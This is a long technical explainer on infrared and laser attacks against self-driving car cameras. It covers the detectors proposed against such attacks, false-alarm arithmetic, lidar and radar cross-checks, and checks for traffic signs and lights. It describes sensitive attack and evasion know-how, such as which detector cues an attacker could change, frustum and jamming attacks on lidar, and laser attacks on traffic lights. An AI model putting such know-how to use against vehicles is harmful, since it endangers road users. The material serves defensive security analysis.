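Kühr and colleagues look for the magenta fringe around a bright infrared source, where green has fallen below its maximum but red and blue are still close to theirs. The fringe surrounds a centre so bright that the camera records it as white. The detector works as follows:

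1. It marks every pixel in which all three colours are close to the maximum.
2. It joins neighbouring marked pixels into regions and discards very small ones.
3. It draws a somewhat larger box around each region, so that the box includes the fringe.
4. It counts how many pixels in the box have a value near the maximum in red, in green and in blue.
5. If both the red count and the blue count are higher than the green count, it reports an infrared source.

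This takes little computing power, and the software can apply it to the whole image without first finding a sign. The team ran it on more than 180,000 images from its experiments with the spinning display. The share of attacks it caught varied widely:

| Test | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 30 cm display, stop sign | 79% |
| 30 cm display, stop sign, at night | 99% |
| 30 cm display, 30 km/h sign | 78% |
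| 30 cm display, 30 km/h sign, at night | 89% |
| 20 cm display, 30 km/h sign | 55% |
| 15 cm portable display | 98% |
| 10 cm display, 30 km/h sign | 66% |
| 30 cm display, away from the most effective position | 69% |

Kühr and colleagues note that the detector catches fewer of the smaller displays, but brightness probably matters more than size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 20-centimetre display was the hardest to catch and the 15-centimetre one was among the easiest. The method needs a saturated centre, which long exposures at night make more likely. It therefore works best at night, when infrared attacks are also strongest.

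The detector raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless images, by far the lowest rate of any of these methods. However, the images are frames from videos of a few test scenes, so most are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, 27,000 images would amount to about 30 of the team's half-minute clips, so the result is closer to evidence from a few dozen scenes than from 27,000.

Those scenes also contained little that could confuse the detector. The team lit the signs with LED headlamps for the night tests, but a filterless camera might record an oncoming car's halogen headlamps with the white centre and magenta fringe that the detector looks for. Security cameras with infrared lamps, low sun and some street lamps could have a similar effect. The software would then flag harmless infrared as an attack. A convincing test would need many hours of ordinary night driving with all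 of these light sources present.

The colour of infrared varies between cameras, so the maker would also have to derive the rule again for each sensor. An RCCC camera has no green or blue pixels, so it can't use this method or the colour step in the speckle detector. This is a serious restriction, since forward cameras often have RCCC or RCCB arrays. A sensor with separate infrared pixels would avoid it by measuring the infrared directly.

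### Why a small false alarm rate is still a problem

A false positive rate of 2.7% seems low, but a car passes many signs and almost none of them are under attack. Suppose a car passes 100 signs a day, the detector makes one decision per sign, and one sign in a million is under attack. The car would then encounter an attack about once in 27 years. The share of alarms that are real is

p × T / (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

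where p is the share of signs under attack, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. For the speckle detector by day, p is 0.000001, T is 0.96 and F is 0.027. The result is about 0.000036, so only one alarm in 28,000 would be real.

| Detector | False alarms per day | False alarms for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and speckle, by day | 2.7 | 28,000 |
| Colour and speckle, at night | 6.7 | 73,000 |
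| Shape count, moving car | 3.4 | 45,000 |
| Red and blue excess | 0.007, or one in 135 days | 75 to 135 |

The attack rate is assumed because nobody knows how common such attacks would be. Even if one sign in a thousand were under attack, the speckle detector would still raise about 28 false alarms by day for each attack it caught. The low figure for the red and blue excess depends on the false alarm rate from the team's own scenes, and a few halogen headlamps could raise it a lot.

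Checking several frames of each sign improves the true positive rate more than it reduces false alarms. A detector that catches 55% of attacked images has many chances to catch the attack as the car approaches, unless it misses every frame for the same reason. False alarms are often caused by something that stays in view, such as a purple sticker or a shadow, which would trigger the detector in frame after frame. Requiring an alarm in two frames would reduce a false alarm rate of 2.7% to about 0.07% only if the false alarms were independent.

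To limit false alarms to one per car per year, a detector would need a false positive rate below about 1 in 36,500 signs. A manufacturer could be reasonably confident of this after testing around 110,000 different harmless signs without a false alarm. For half of all alarms to be real at the assumed attack rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in a million, and the same test would require around three million signs. Manufacturers can collect that many images from their fleets, but university teams generally can't.

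The published false alarm rates are too high for a car to brake hard or hand control to the driver at every alarm. An alarm is more useful if it prompts the car to check the sign against another source of information, which does little harm when the alarm is false.

### What each detector would miss

Each team designed its detector around its own attack and tested it only on that attack. Even the two most recent detectors, from 2025 and 2026, appear to have no published results on the other infrared attacks. Zimmer and colleagues wanted to include the speckle detector in a comparison but could not get its code. How well a detector would handle a different attack is therefore a matter of inference from the cue it uses:

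| Cue | Tested on | Would probably miss | What an informed attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reflection on the road | Lamp pointed at the camera | Light projected onto signs | The spread of the beam |
| False colour and speckle | Laser spot on a sign | Lamps and LED displays | The type of light source |
| Number of shapes | Lamp pattern on a sign | A single spot or disc | The complexity of the pattern |
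| Red and blue excess | LED display at a sign | Light too weak to saturate the pixels | The brightness |

A laser spot adds perhaps one or two shapes to a sign, so a threshold of 9 or 22 shapes is unlikely to catch it. Many laser attacks work without saturating the pixels, so the detector for excess red and blue would have no white centre to start from. The lamp patterns have many shapes, but they lack the speckle that the laser detector needs.

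The last column of the table matters because these detectors are not secret. Sato and colleagues chose to test PatchCleanser rather than a detector of unusual patterns because attackers who know how such a detector works can usually adapt to it. The same objection applies to the speckle detector they then proposed and to the other three. None of the teams tested its detector against an attacker trying to avoid it, so the published catch rates apply only to attackers who don't try.

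Changing an attack to avoid a detector can make it weaker. In the digital tests by Zimmer and colleagues, forcing a particular wrong answer took about three times as many blocks as causing any wrong answer. A shape counter might therefore prevent an attacker from turning a stop sign into a chosen speed limit, even if a simpler pattern could still make the sign unreadable. A dimmer display would be harder to detect but might also fool fewer classifiers. A maker can measure whether the attack still works after such changes, which is more informative than the detector's catch rate against the original attack.

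Running several detectors together would cover more kinds of attack, but their false alarms would add up. If their false alarms are independent, the speckle detector and the shape counter together would flag about 6 in 100 harmless signs by day and 10 in 100 at night. The detector for red and blue excess would add almost no false alarms if its low rate holds on ordinary roads. It is also the simplest to run, so it is the best candidate for further testing on RGGB cameras. However, it would need a second detector to catch weaker light, and the two detectors that examine the sign are not yet accurate enough to do this without frequent false alarms.

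## Confirming objects with lidar and radar

An infrared lamp can look like a vehicle's tail lights to a camera, but it has no vehicle body to reflect a lidar's pulses or a radar's radio waves. A car with either sensor can therefore check whether an object in the camera image is there, without having to recognise the attacker's light. This works for solid objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, but not for the number on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Even with these sensors, the car may accept a false camera image if its software combines their data incorrectly.

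### Blending and cross-checking

Most sensor fusion blends the sensors' readings into one weighted estimate. A common rule weights each reading x by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error σ:

blended value = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a car in an indoor car park estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, a wall 40 metres ahead. The radar measures 40 metres, but radio interference gives it a typical error of 4 metres. An attacker's lamp makes the camera detect a vehicle at 10 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The camera's weight is 1 and the radar's is 1/16, so the blended distance is about 11.8 metres, and the car would brake for a vehicle that isn't there.

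A Kalman filter, the usual method for updating such estimates over time, gives the same result. If it starts from the radar's 40 metres with a variance of 16 and then receives the camera's reading of 10 metres with a variance of 1, its gain is 16/(16 + 1), or 0.94, so the estimate moves 94% of the way from 40 metres to 10.

The blended estimate has a typical error of 0.97 metres, smaller than either sensor's own. The software calculates this figure from the error it assumes for each sensor, not from what the sensors measured, so the figure stays the same even when they disagree by 30 metres.

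If both sensors had measured the same obstacle, their readings would typically differ by √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 metres, but they differ by more than seven times that. A cross-check that accepts the camera's vehicle only if the readings differ by no more than three times the typical amount would reject it. Many Kalman filters have a similar limit. Exceeding it shows that the readings conflict, but not which one is wrong.

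Real tracking software often checks whether two readings belong to the same object before combining them. It might then list the wall and the phantom vehicle separately instead of averaging their distances. The phantom would still be listed as an object detected only by the camera, and the car would need a rule for handling such objects.

Sensor weights that adapt to the conditions can make the problem worse. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks involving heat, warns about systems that rely on a thermal camera when the ordinary camera's image is dark. An attacker who fools only the thermal camera can then determine the combined result.

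Neural networks also combine sensor data. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes two main designs. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before a network detects objects. Late fusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then merges the results. Many recent networks combine the data at an intermediate stage.

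Late fusion makes cross-checking easier because it preserves each sensor's separate detections. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds that late fusion with fixed rules is easier to debug and lets engineers add safety rules. A manufacturer that prefers early fusion can still run a separate lidar detector alongside it and compare the results.

### How to check an object

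For each object in the camera image, the software looks at what the lidar and radar measured in the same direction:

1. It projects the lidar points into the image, using the known positions and angles of the two sensors.
2. It keeps the points that fall inside the box the camera software drew around the object.
3. It estimates the object's distance and size from the image and calculates how many lidar points to expect.
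4. It counts the points near that distance, and separately those in front of it and behind it.
5. It looks for a radar track, meaning a series of radar readings from one object, with a matching direction, distance and speed.
6. It labels the object confirmed, contradicted or unresolved.

Points closer than the expected distance may mean another object is blocking the lidar's view. Points well beyond it mean the laser passed through the place where the object should be.

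The projection has to be accurate. With the 6-millimetre lens and 3-micrometre pixels from the earlier example, a car 1.8 metres wide is 72 pixels wide at 50 metres. An alignment error of 0.2 degrees shifts the lidar points by 7 pixels, or about a tenth of the car's width, which is tolerable. Timing can matter more. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) reports that the lidar behind KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, takes about 100 milliseconds per rotation. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each get 2.8 metres closer in that time, so the software has to correct for movement.

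Late-fusion systems often compare boxes instead of counting points. They project the lidar's box into the image and divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size and offset sideways by a quarter of their width, the result is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. The software accepts the match if the result exceeds a threshold. But this method only works if the lidar software has recognised the object, and the software can miss an object that the lidar has clearly measured. Counting points tests more directly whether something solid is there.

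### How many lidar points to expect

A lidar sends out pulses at regular angular steps, so the number that hit an object depends on the angle it covers. For an object of width w and height h at distance d, with steps of a degrees horizontally and b degrees vertically:

number of points ≈ (57.3 × w / (d × a)) × (57.3 × h / (d × b))

The factor 57.3 converts radians to degrees. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers 2.06 by 1.72 degrees at 50 metres. With steps of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees, that makes about 20.6 columns and 8.6 rows, or roughly 180 points. The number falls with the square of the distance:

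| Distance | Car, 1.8 by 1.5 m | Pedestrian, 0.5 by 1.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 709 | 223 |
| 50 m | 177 | 56 |
| 100 m | 44 | 14 |
| 200 m | 11 | 3 or 4 |

If the camera detects a car at 50 metres and the lidar gets no points from it, the car is probably a phantom. Dark paint and sloping glass return less light, but even if each of the 180 pulses that should hit the car had a 90% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing them all would be 0.9^180, or about 6 in a billion.

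That calculation assumes each point is lost independently, but fog or dirt on the lidar can remove every point at once, so the software should check that the lidar is still receiving pulses reflected from the road and nearby objects. Points from behind the supposed car are the best evidence, because they show that the lidar works in that direction and that nothing solid was in the way.

A lack of lidar returns from a pedestrian at 200 metres is much weaker evidence. Only three or four pulses hit a pedestrian at that range, and if half of pulses fail to return, all of them will be missing about one time in eleven. But the car can usually wait for better evidence. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking on a dry road, it needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h. At that distance, the lidar should get about 26 points from a car and 8 from a pedestrian.

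A few lidar points aren't enough to confirm an object, because an attacker's equipment can return them too. A drone 30 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high returns about two points at 50 metres. The software should require a reasonable share of the points expected from the object the camera reports, and check that they form the right shape. If someone projects an infrared picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera's bounding box will contain plenty of lidar points, but they will lie flat on the ground.

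### Phantoms, hidden objects and blinded cameras

Requiring two sensors to agree protects against phantoms but makes it easier to hide a real object. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 5% of real objects, each produce a false object in 1% of cases, and make their errors independently:

| | Both sensors must agree | Either sensor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects missed, no attack | 9.75% | 0.25% |
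| Real objects missed when an attack hides them from the camera | 100% | 5% |
| False objects accepted, no attack | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| False objects accepted when an attack puts them in the camera image | 1% | 100% |

Neither rule is safe on its own. A better rule treats the camera and lidar differently. If the lidar clearly detects a solid object in the car's path, the car accepts it whether or not the camera does. If only the camera detects an object, the car checks for confirmation, but it rejects the object only if the lidar was working, had a clear view and should have received many points from such an object. Otherwise, the car treats the object as unresolved.

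*Seeing is Deceiving*, a 2025 study of mirror attacks on lidar, notes that cameras and lidar can disagree without an attack. In the dark, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects clearly, and a simple check for agreement would discard the obstacle as a phantom. A reflective road sign can be obvious to a camera but return few lidar points.

A blinded camera gives the software no boxes to check, so the software has to start from the lidar and radar detections instead. If the lidar and radar detect several vehicles that should be in plain view and the camera detects none, the camera is probably blocked or blinded. A car could make this comparison separately for each camera and so detect the loss of just one or two. The Tesla in the 2021 infrared study gave a warning only after all three forward cameras had failed.

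### What radar can and cannot confirm

Infrared lamps and lasers do not affect radar, because its antennas do not respond to infrared light. Automotive radars commonly work at around 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, more than 4,000 times that of near-infrared light. An attacker can still fool a radar with false radio signals, but this takes separate equipment.

Radar is best at checking moving vehicles. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h and its camera reports another vehicle ahead at the same speed. The distance between them stays constant, while the road and stationary objects beside it approach at 50 km/h. Radar can distinguish a real vehicle from that background by its Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by relative motion. If the radar finds no matching vehicle, the one the camera reported is probably a phantom.

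A stationary vehicle is much harder to confirm. It approaches at the same speed as the road surface, guard rails, manhole covers and bridges, so its Doppler shift doesn't distinguish it from them. Radar also measures direction less precisely than a camera or lidar, as Khan and colleagues note. A radar with a resolution of 3 degrees can separate objects 50 metres away only if they are at least 2.6 metres apart. At 100 metres, the gap must be at least 5.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. Many radars also measure height poorly or not at all, so a bridge can resemble a stopped vehicle underneath it.

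To avoid braking for bridges, driver-assistance software has often ignored stationary radar echoes unless the camera also detects something there. If an infrared attack makes the camera report a phantom stopped car under a bridge, the echo from the bridge may seem to confirm it. If the software has filtered out stationary echoes, the lack of an echo isn't evidence that the car is a phantom. Newer radars that also measure height should reduce the problem, but lidar is the better check for stationary objects.

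### Two early experiments on complete cars

In the 2021 infrared study, Wang and colleagues had to attack all three of the Tesla Model 3's forward cameras to make it show phantom vehicles, because the car combined their images. They blinded two with an infrared lamp and used infrared LEDs on a drone to mislead the third. There was one real vehicle ahead, but the car displayed a sedan turning left, a truck and a pedestrian. The team thinks the car mistook the LEDs for a vehicle's rear lights.

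The three cameras provided only a weak cross-check, since infrared light could disable all of them. Wang and colleagues do not say whether this Model 3 had a radar, so it is unclear whether the software overrode radar data or had none. They also give no success rate for the phantom vehicles. The experiment shows that the attack was possible on that car in 2021, but not how often it would work on a current one.

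The car-park experiment is more informative about fusion because that test car also had lidar and radar. The team placed 74 blinking infrared LEDs around the car park to confuse the camera-based positioning, which matched points between images every six frames. The calculated path was smooth and close to the real one without the attack, but during the attack it broke into pieces and at one point showed the car driving into the sky.

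The lidars and radars couldn't correct this, because the positioning method didn't use their data. A second sensor protects only the functions that use it. A car may check every vehicle it detects against its lidar and still get lost because of an attack on its cameras, so engineers have to add a cross-check to each function.

Even the wheel-speed sensors would have helped with positioning. The test car drove at no more than 5 mph, and six frames at 30 frames per second take 0.2 seconds, so the car could move at most about 45 centimetres between matches. The software could have rejected any larger jump, as well as any sudden climb. These checks would not have provided the car's correct position, but the car could have stopped or used another positioning method.

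Matching lidar scans to a map is one such method, but attackers can target it too. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes false laser signals that make a lidar-based system miscalculate its position. It also presents a defence that suppresses the sudden errors, though its best settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

### When a camera attack gets through the blend

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could defeat camera-lidar fusion through the camera alone. They used printed patterns to make six fusion networks overlook real objects, without changing the lidar data. They measured detection with mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed objects and false detections.

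| Test | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision of BEVFusion-PKU, pattern on the background | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| Mean average precision of BEVFusion-MIT, pattern on the background | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| Mean average precision of the other four networks, pattern on the background | 0.724 to 0.850 | 0.716 to 0.862 |
| Average score of a target object across all six networks, pattern on the object | 0.728 | 0.156 |

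A pattern on the road or another part of the background seriously affected only two of the six networks. But when the team put the pattern on the object, all six gave it a much lower score. In another test, with photographs of real pedestrians and a printed pattern, the average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

The lidar points still showed each object clearly, but the networks failed to detect it because the false image features spread into the combined data. A separate lidar-only detector would not have received those features, which is a good reason to run one alongside the fusion network.

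These results probably overstate what an infrared attacker could achieve. The team used the networks' internal calculations to optimise each pattern, and a printed pattern allows finer control than a lamp or laser. The attacks hid objects but didn't create phantoms.

Camera-radar fusion can fail in a similar way. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated eight kinds of camera disturbance, such as blur and lens distortion, and three kinds of false or missing radar data. They tested two networks that detect objects and three that estimate distance.

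| Disturbance | RADIANT, mean average precision | CRN, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest vertical motion blur in the camera | 0.363 to 0.272 | 0.473 to 0.354 |
| 50% extra false radar points | 0.380 to 0.372 | 0.575 to 0.537 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.380 to 0.370 | 0.575 to 0.559 |

The effect of the blur was probably greater than the table suggests, because the team altered only the front camera's images in a dataset recorded with six cameras. For several kinds of disturbance, RADIANT's result stopped falling at about 0.27, perhaps because it had lost nearly everything in front but still detected objects in the other directions. One of the distance networks did much worse, and even the weakest vertical blur increased its average error from 2.0 to 7.2 metres.

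Zhou and colleagues explain that such object detectors commonly find possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. This makes the detector robust against false radar data, but it also prevents the radar from revealing an object the camera has missed. Although radar is immune to infrared light, its data may therefore do little to protect a network designed this way. The team recommends estimating each sensor's reliability, checking whether the sensors agree and switching to another sensor when one fails badly.

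### What consistency checks catch

Fusion stops simple attacks on lidar. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that a fusion system can filter out false lidar points if they don't match anything in the camera image. The same principle should apply in reverse to an infrared phantom, which appears in the image but has no matching lidar points.

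The study also presents the frustum attack, which gets around the check. A frustum is the pyramid-shaped region of space that a box in the camera image covers. The attacker adds false lidar points inside a real object's frustum but at a different distance, so the points still fall inside the camera's box. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that this attack defeated all eight detection algorithms tested, including lidar-only and fusion designs.

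Checking size as well as direction would make the attack harder. A car 1.8 metres wide at 50 metres spans 2.06 degrees of the camera's view. If false lidar points put it at 30 metres, an object spanning the same angle would be 1.08 metres wide, too narrow for a car. Small changes in distance would still pass this check, because cars vary in width and the camera's box is never exact.

Mirrors require another kind of check because they can create false lidar points without emitting any signal. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a test of whether the points could have come from pulses that bounced only once. *Seeing is Deceiving* reports that a thermal camera also exposed these false objects, since it measured only the background temperature where the lidar had placed them.

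Some consistency checks compare two networks that use the same camera. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a network that draws boxes around objects with one that outlines them pixel by pixel. This can catch a pattern that fools only one of them. But if an infrared lamp looks like a tail light to the camera, both networks receive the same misleading image and may make the same mistake. Lidar and radar provide more independent evidence because they measure something different from what the camera measures.

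### Attacks that fool more than one sensor

Cross-checking works only if at least one sensor gives a correct result. Cao and colleagues defeated this safeguard by changing the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that both the camera and the lidar software failed to detect them. Shape affects both sensors, whereas a sticker or a lamp mainly affects the camera.

In tests with 100 recorded driving scenes for each of three objects, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. A 3D-printed version escaped lidar detection in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene it escaped both sensors in 85% to 90% of positions. In a simulation, a car running Baidu's Apollo software drove towards the altered cone at 30 km/h and hit it in all 100 runs, but it stopped every time for a normal cone.

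The attack required full knowledge of the detection software, though objects designed for one system also worked on others about 75% of the time. The best software defence reduced the success rate only to 66%. Counting lidar points might work better than a neural network, since the cone was solid and still reflected laser pulses. The team did not test this, and an object as small as a cone returns few points at a distance. The team suggests adding radar or more cameras and lidars at different positions, but warns that a suitable shape might also affect radar. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a later attack in which one object misled camera, lidar and radar together.

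People can see such an object, though. With a cross-check in place, an attacker who wants to stay invisible would have to pair the infrared light with false lidar signals that match it in position and time, which is much harder than pointing a lamp at a camera.

### Infrared lasers can disturb lidar

Lidar is only partly independent of a filterless camera, because both detect infrared light. Many vehicle lidars work near 905 nanometres, a wavelength that silicon cameras also detect, so a laser at that wavelength could affect both sensors. The infrared sources in the camera experiments, at 780 to 860 nanometres, would probably have little effect on a lidar, because its receiver normally has a filter that passes only a narrow band around its own wavelength. None of the four camera studies measured effects on lidar.

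*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that sends pulses much faster than the lidar does. The receiver registers them as the lidar's own returning pulses, and the measured points become almost random. Jamming is fairly easy, but *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that abrupt changes in the density of points usually reveal it. Attackers can also try to create a particular false object, but this takes precise aim and timing, which are hard to maintain against a moving car.

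Random points could still confirm a phantom if the software only counted them. If jamming put 180 points inside the camera's box, spread evenly over distances up to 100 metres, only about seven would fall within a given 4-metre range, far fewer than a real car at 50 metres would return. Checking the distance of the points therefore helps distinguish jamming from a solid object.

An attacker who creates false objects can also add only a limited number of points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that the equipment used could reliably add at most 200 points in an attack meant to simulate a vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead. The lidar in the worked example should receive about 6,900 points from a car at 8 metres, so 200 would be suspiciously few. At 50 metres, however, 200 points would be enough for a complete car. Attack equipment may also have improved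 since 2020.

False signals can also remove objects. The attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) made a lidar lose the points from real pedestrians and vehicles, and also worked against three camera-lidar fusion designs. One design, which combined separate camera and lidar detections, always failed when almost all the points were missing. The camera could still detect the obstacle, but the software had no lidar detection to match with it. This is another reason for a car not to discard an object just because one sensor finds nothing.

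Lidars that vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature are harder to spoof, and *D-SLAMSpoof* recommends them as an effective defence against false points. For a car with an ordinary 905-nanometre lidar, a cutoff filter on the camera also makes checking the two sensors against each other more reliable, because an infrared laser would then have much less effect on the camera. Radar can also confirm objects, at least moving ones, and infrared light doesn't affect it.

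### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test that used a real infrared source to attack the camera of a car that confirms the camera's detections with lidar or radar. The Tesla experiment involved several cameras, and the car-park experiment targeted a function that didn't use the other sensors. The later infrared studies tested sign recognition, which lidar and radar can't check in the same way.

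Khan and Hasan simulated an infrared attack on the camera and a simultaneous attack on the lidar. They inserted pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes, with matching lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detection software accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, so the attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases overall.

We can infer little from this about an infrared lamp alone. The inserted pictures were copies of real objects, not magenta spots or patterns, and the simulation assumed that the attacker could align and time both signals. Khan and Hasan also did not report what happened with the false picture but no false lidar points. Defenders need that comparison most, because it would show whether the lack of lidar points was enough to reject the phantom. The detector was based on PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar data alone, so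 the lidar points may account for most of the success.

Khan and colleagues found a wider gap in the research. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, only 7 examined attacks on fusion and only 15 included real-world tests. They also found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it stops the attack in question.

A carmaker could run the test on a closed track with a lidar, a radar and a camera without an infrared cutoff filter. It would need to record how often the car accepts moving and stationary infrared phantoms, with and without the cross-check. It would also have to drive the same software past many real pedestrians and stopped cars in rain and darkness, because a check that sometimes rejects a real person is useless even if it rejects every phantom.

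## Checking traffic signs and lights, and acting on a disagreement

Lidar and radar can show that nothing solid stands where the camera reports a vehicle. They help much less when the camera misreads a sign, because the sign is there. Researchers have also demonstrated infrared attacks most thoroughly on signs. To check a sign or the colour of a traffic light, a car needs other sources of information and a rule for what to do when they disagree with the camera.

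### What lidar and radar can tell about a sign

Radar can't detect what is printed on a sign, because ink and reflective film are much thinner than its 4-millimetre wavelength and barely change the echo. A 30 sign and an 80 sign therefore return nearly the same echo. Radar also can't measure the colour of a lamp.

Lidar measures a sign's position, outline and reflectivity, but usually can't read the message. It uses a single infrared wavelength, which inks of different colours may reflect almost equally. Even if the digits stand out, there are too few points to read them. With the angular steps from the earlier example (0.1 and 0.2 degrees), the points on a sign 30 metres away are 5 centimetres apart horizontally and 10 vertically. A round sign 60 centimetres wide gets about 11 columns and 6 rows of points, but a 3 differs from an 8 only by short strokes a few centimetres wide. At 10 metres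 the sign gets about 34 columns and 17 rows, which might be enough, but a car at 50 km/h passes it 0.7 seconds later.

Lidar can distinguish some signs by shape, though not by colour. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in their 2021 infrared study when they argue that only the camera can determine an object's shape, colour and texture. An American speed limit sign is a rectangle, while a stop sign is an octagon, so it is missing a triangle about 22 centimetres wide and high at each corner. Lidar can detect those missing corners at 30 metres, so it could expose a stop sign that the camera reports as a speed limit. The check is harder in Europe, where speed limit signs are round. The corners of an octagon 75 centimetres wide stick out only 3 centimetres beyond a circle of the same width, so the car would have to be closer or combine several scans.

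The outline of a round sign doesn't show whether the sign reads 30 or 80. If an attack hides a sign completely, lidar may still detect a bright, flat plate that the camera has not identified. That is a reason to check again, but advertising boards and direction signs can produce the same result.

### The false red light and the checks it suggests

A real traffic light with three lamps is about a metre high. The model traffic light that Wang and colleagues fitted with infrared lamps measured about 31 by 26 by 14 centimetres, and the Tesla still displayed it as a red light. They conclude that the car did not check the light's size. With 30 watts of infrared, the car also displayed a stop line, but they do not report whether it braked.

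When the model traffic light was lower than 2.45 metres, the car classified it as an obstacle. American rules require at least 8 feet (2.44 metres) of clearance below a roadside traffic light, so the software may have included a height check. Such a check is worth having, but an attacker can get around it by raising the light.

Size is harder to fake, but the car needs to know the distance to measure it. With the 6-millimetre lens and 3-micrometre pixels used earlier, a 31-centimetre model 10 metres away is 62 pixels high. So is a 1-metre traffic light 32 metres away. Lidar can tell them apart directly. A car without lidar can measure how quickly the image grows. If it grows from s₁ to s₂ pixels while the car drives Δ metres towards the light, the distance at the start was

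d = Δ × s₂ / (s₂ − s₁)

After the car has travelled 3 metres, which takes 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h, the image of the model has grown to 89 pixels and that of the real light to only 69. The formula gives a distance of about 10 metres for the model and 32 for the real light. Even if the measured growth is wrong by two pixels, the estimate for the real light stays between about 25 and 46 metres.

The height check needs the correct distance too. To a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a light 2.45 metres high and 10 metres away appears in the same direction as one 4.8 metres high and 32 metres away.

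The car can also check the light's position and recent history:

- Does the map show a traffic light here?
- Do the other lights for the same lane show the same colour?
- Is the lit lamp in the right place in the housing?
- Did the light turn amber before it turned red?

Amber usually lasts at least 3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres. A light that turns from green to red without showing amber is suspicious. A red light that first appears 10 metres ahead on a straight road is also suspicious. The Tesla reported the false red light only within about that distance. To stop in 10 metres from 50 km/h, a car would have to brake about as hard as its tyres allow on a dry road.

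These checks need few extra resources because they use data the car already has. But if an attacker put infrared lamps inside a real traffic light, the false signal would pass the checks on size, height and map position. The car would then have to rely on the history, the position of the lit lamp and the other lights at the junction.

### Lasers aimed at traffic lights

An attacker may be able to make an unlit traffic lamp look lit without touching it. Older lights have a mirror behind each bulb, and in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues created this effect by scattering laser light off the mirror. In their moving test, an infrared laser made one recognition model classify red as green in 86% of frames and green as red in all of them, though the camera moved at only 2.6 km/h in a dim indoor space.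 A second model, from the self-driving software Autoware, still classified red correctly under infrared in the stationary tests.

The team tested only a traffic light with incandescent bulbs, so the results may not apply to LED lights. A cutoff filter should block the infrared laser, but not the visible red and green lasers that also worked in the attack.

When the traffic light is working, the attack makes two lamps appear lit at once. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest using this as a warning sign. The software would have to allow for normal combinations, such as red with amber in Britain and Germany, or red with a green arrow. The check fails during a power cut, when only the lamp targeted by the laser appears lit.

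Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, instead aimed visible lasers at the camera, which a cutoff filter would not block. Most vehicle cameras record an image row by row, so a short pulse colours only a band of rows. The highest average success rates were 30% for turning red into green and 86.25% for turning green into red. Because the band runs across the image, software could look for the same tint on either side of the traffic light.

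In both studies, making a green light look red was easier than making a red light look green. This is the safer error, but it means a car's response to a false red light deserves as much thought as its ability to detect one.

### Other sources of confirmation

| Source | Coverage | How old the information can be | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Mapped roads, but often not new roads, indoor sites or roadworks | Days to years | Changed or temporary limits, or a match to the wrong one of two parallel roads |
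| Signal broadcast by the traffic light | Equipped junctions, for cars with a receiver | Usually under a second by direct radio, possibly longer through a mobile network | A signal matched to the wrong lane, a hacked controller or a forged message |
| Other vehicles' reports | Roads that connected cars use often | Seconds to days | The same attack on every car, or false reports |
| Second camera with a cutoff filter | Wherever the car goes | Current | Glare, dirt, visible-light attacks and shared software errors |
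| Memory of an earlier reading | Signs the car has already seen | Seconds on one approach, months between trips | A false reading stored as if it were real, or a sign that has changed |

A car can use a map to check a speed limit, a stop sign or the presence of a traffic light, but not the light's colour. A disagreement with the map is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose the map is wrong about one sign in 100 and, as in the earlier example, one sign in a million is under attack. A map error is then 10,000 times more likely than an attack to be the cause. A car that passes 100 signs a day would encounter about one disagreement a day from map errors alone. The true error rate varies by road and map supplier, and none of the infrared studies measured it.

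A broadcast from the traffic light is the only source in the table that gives the colour without using a camera. The car should check the timestamp on each message, because at 50 km/h it travels 14 metres in one second. A digital signature can prove who sent a message but not that it is correct, so a hacked traffic-light controller could send signed but false messages. Bhupathiraju and colleagues point to earlier research on breaking into these controllers. International rules offer little help so far. The UN working group on automated driving left connectivity out of its first rules, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

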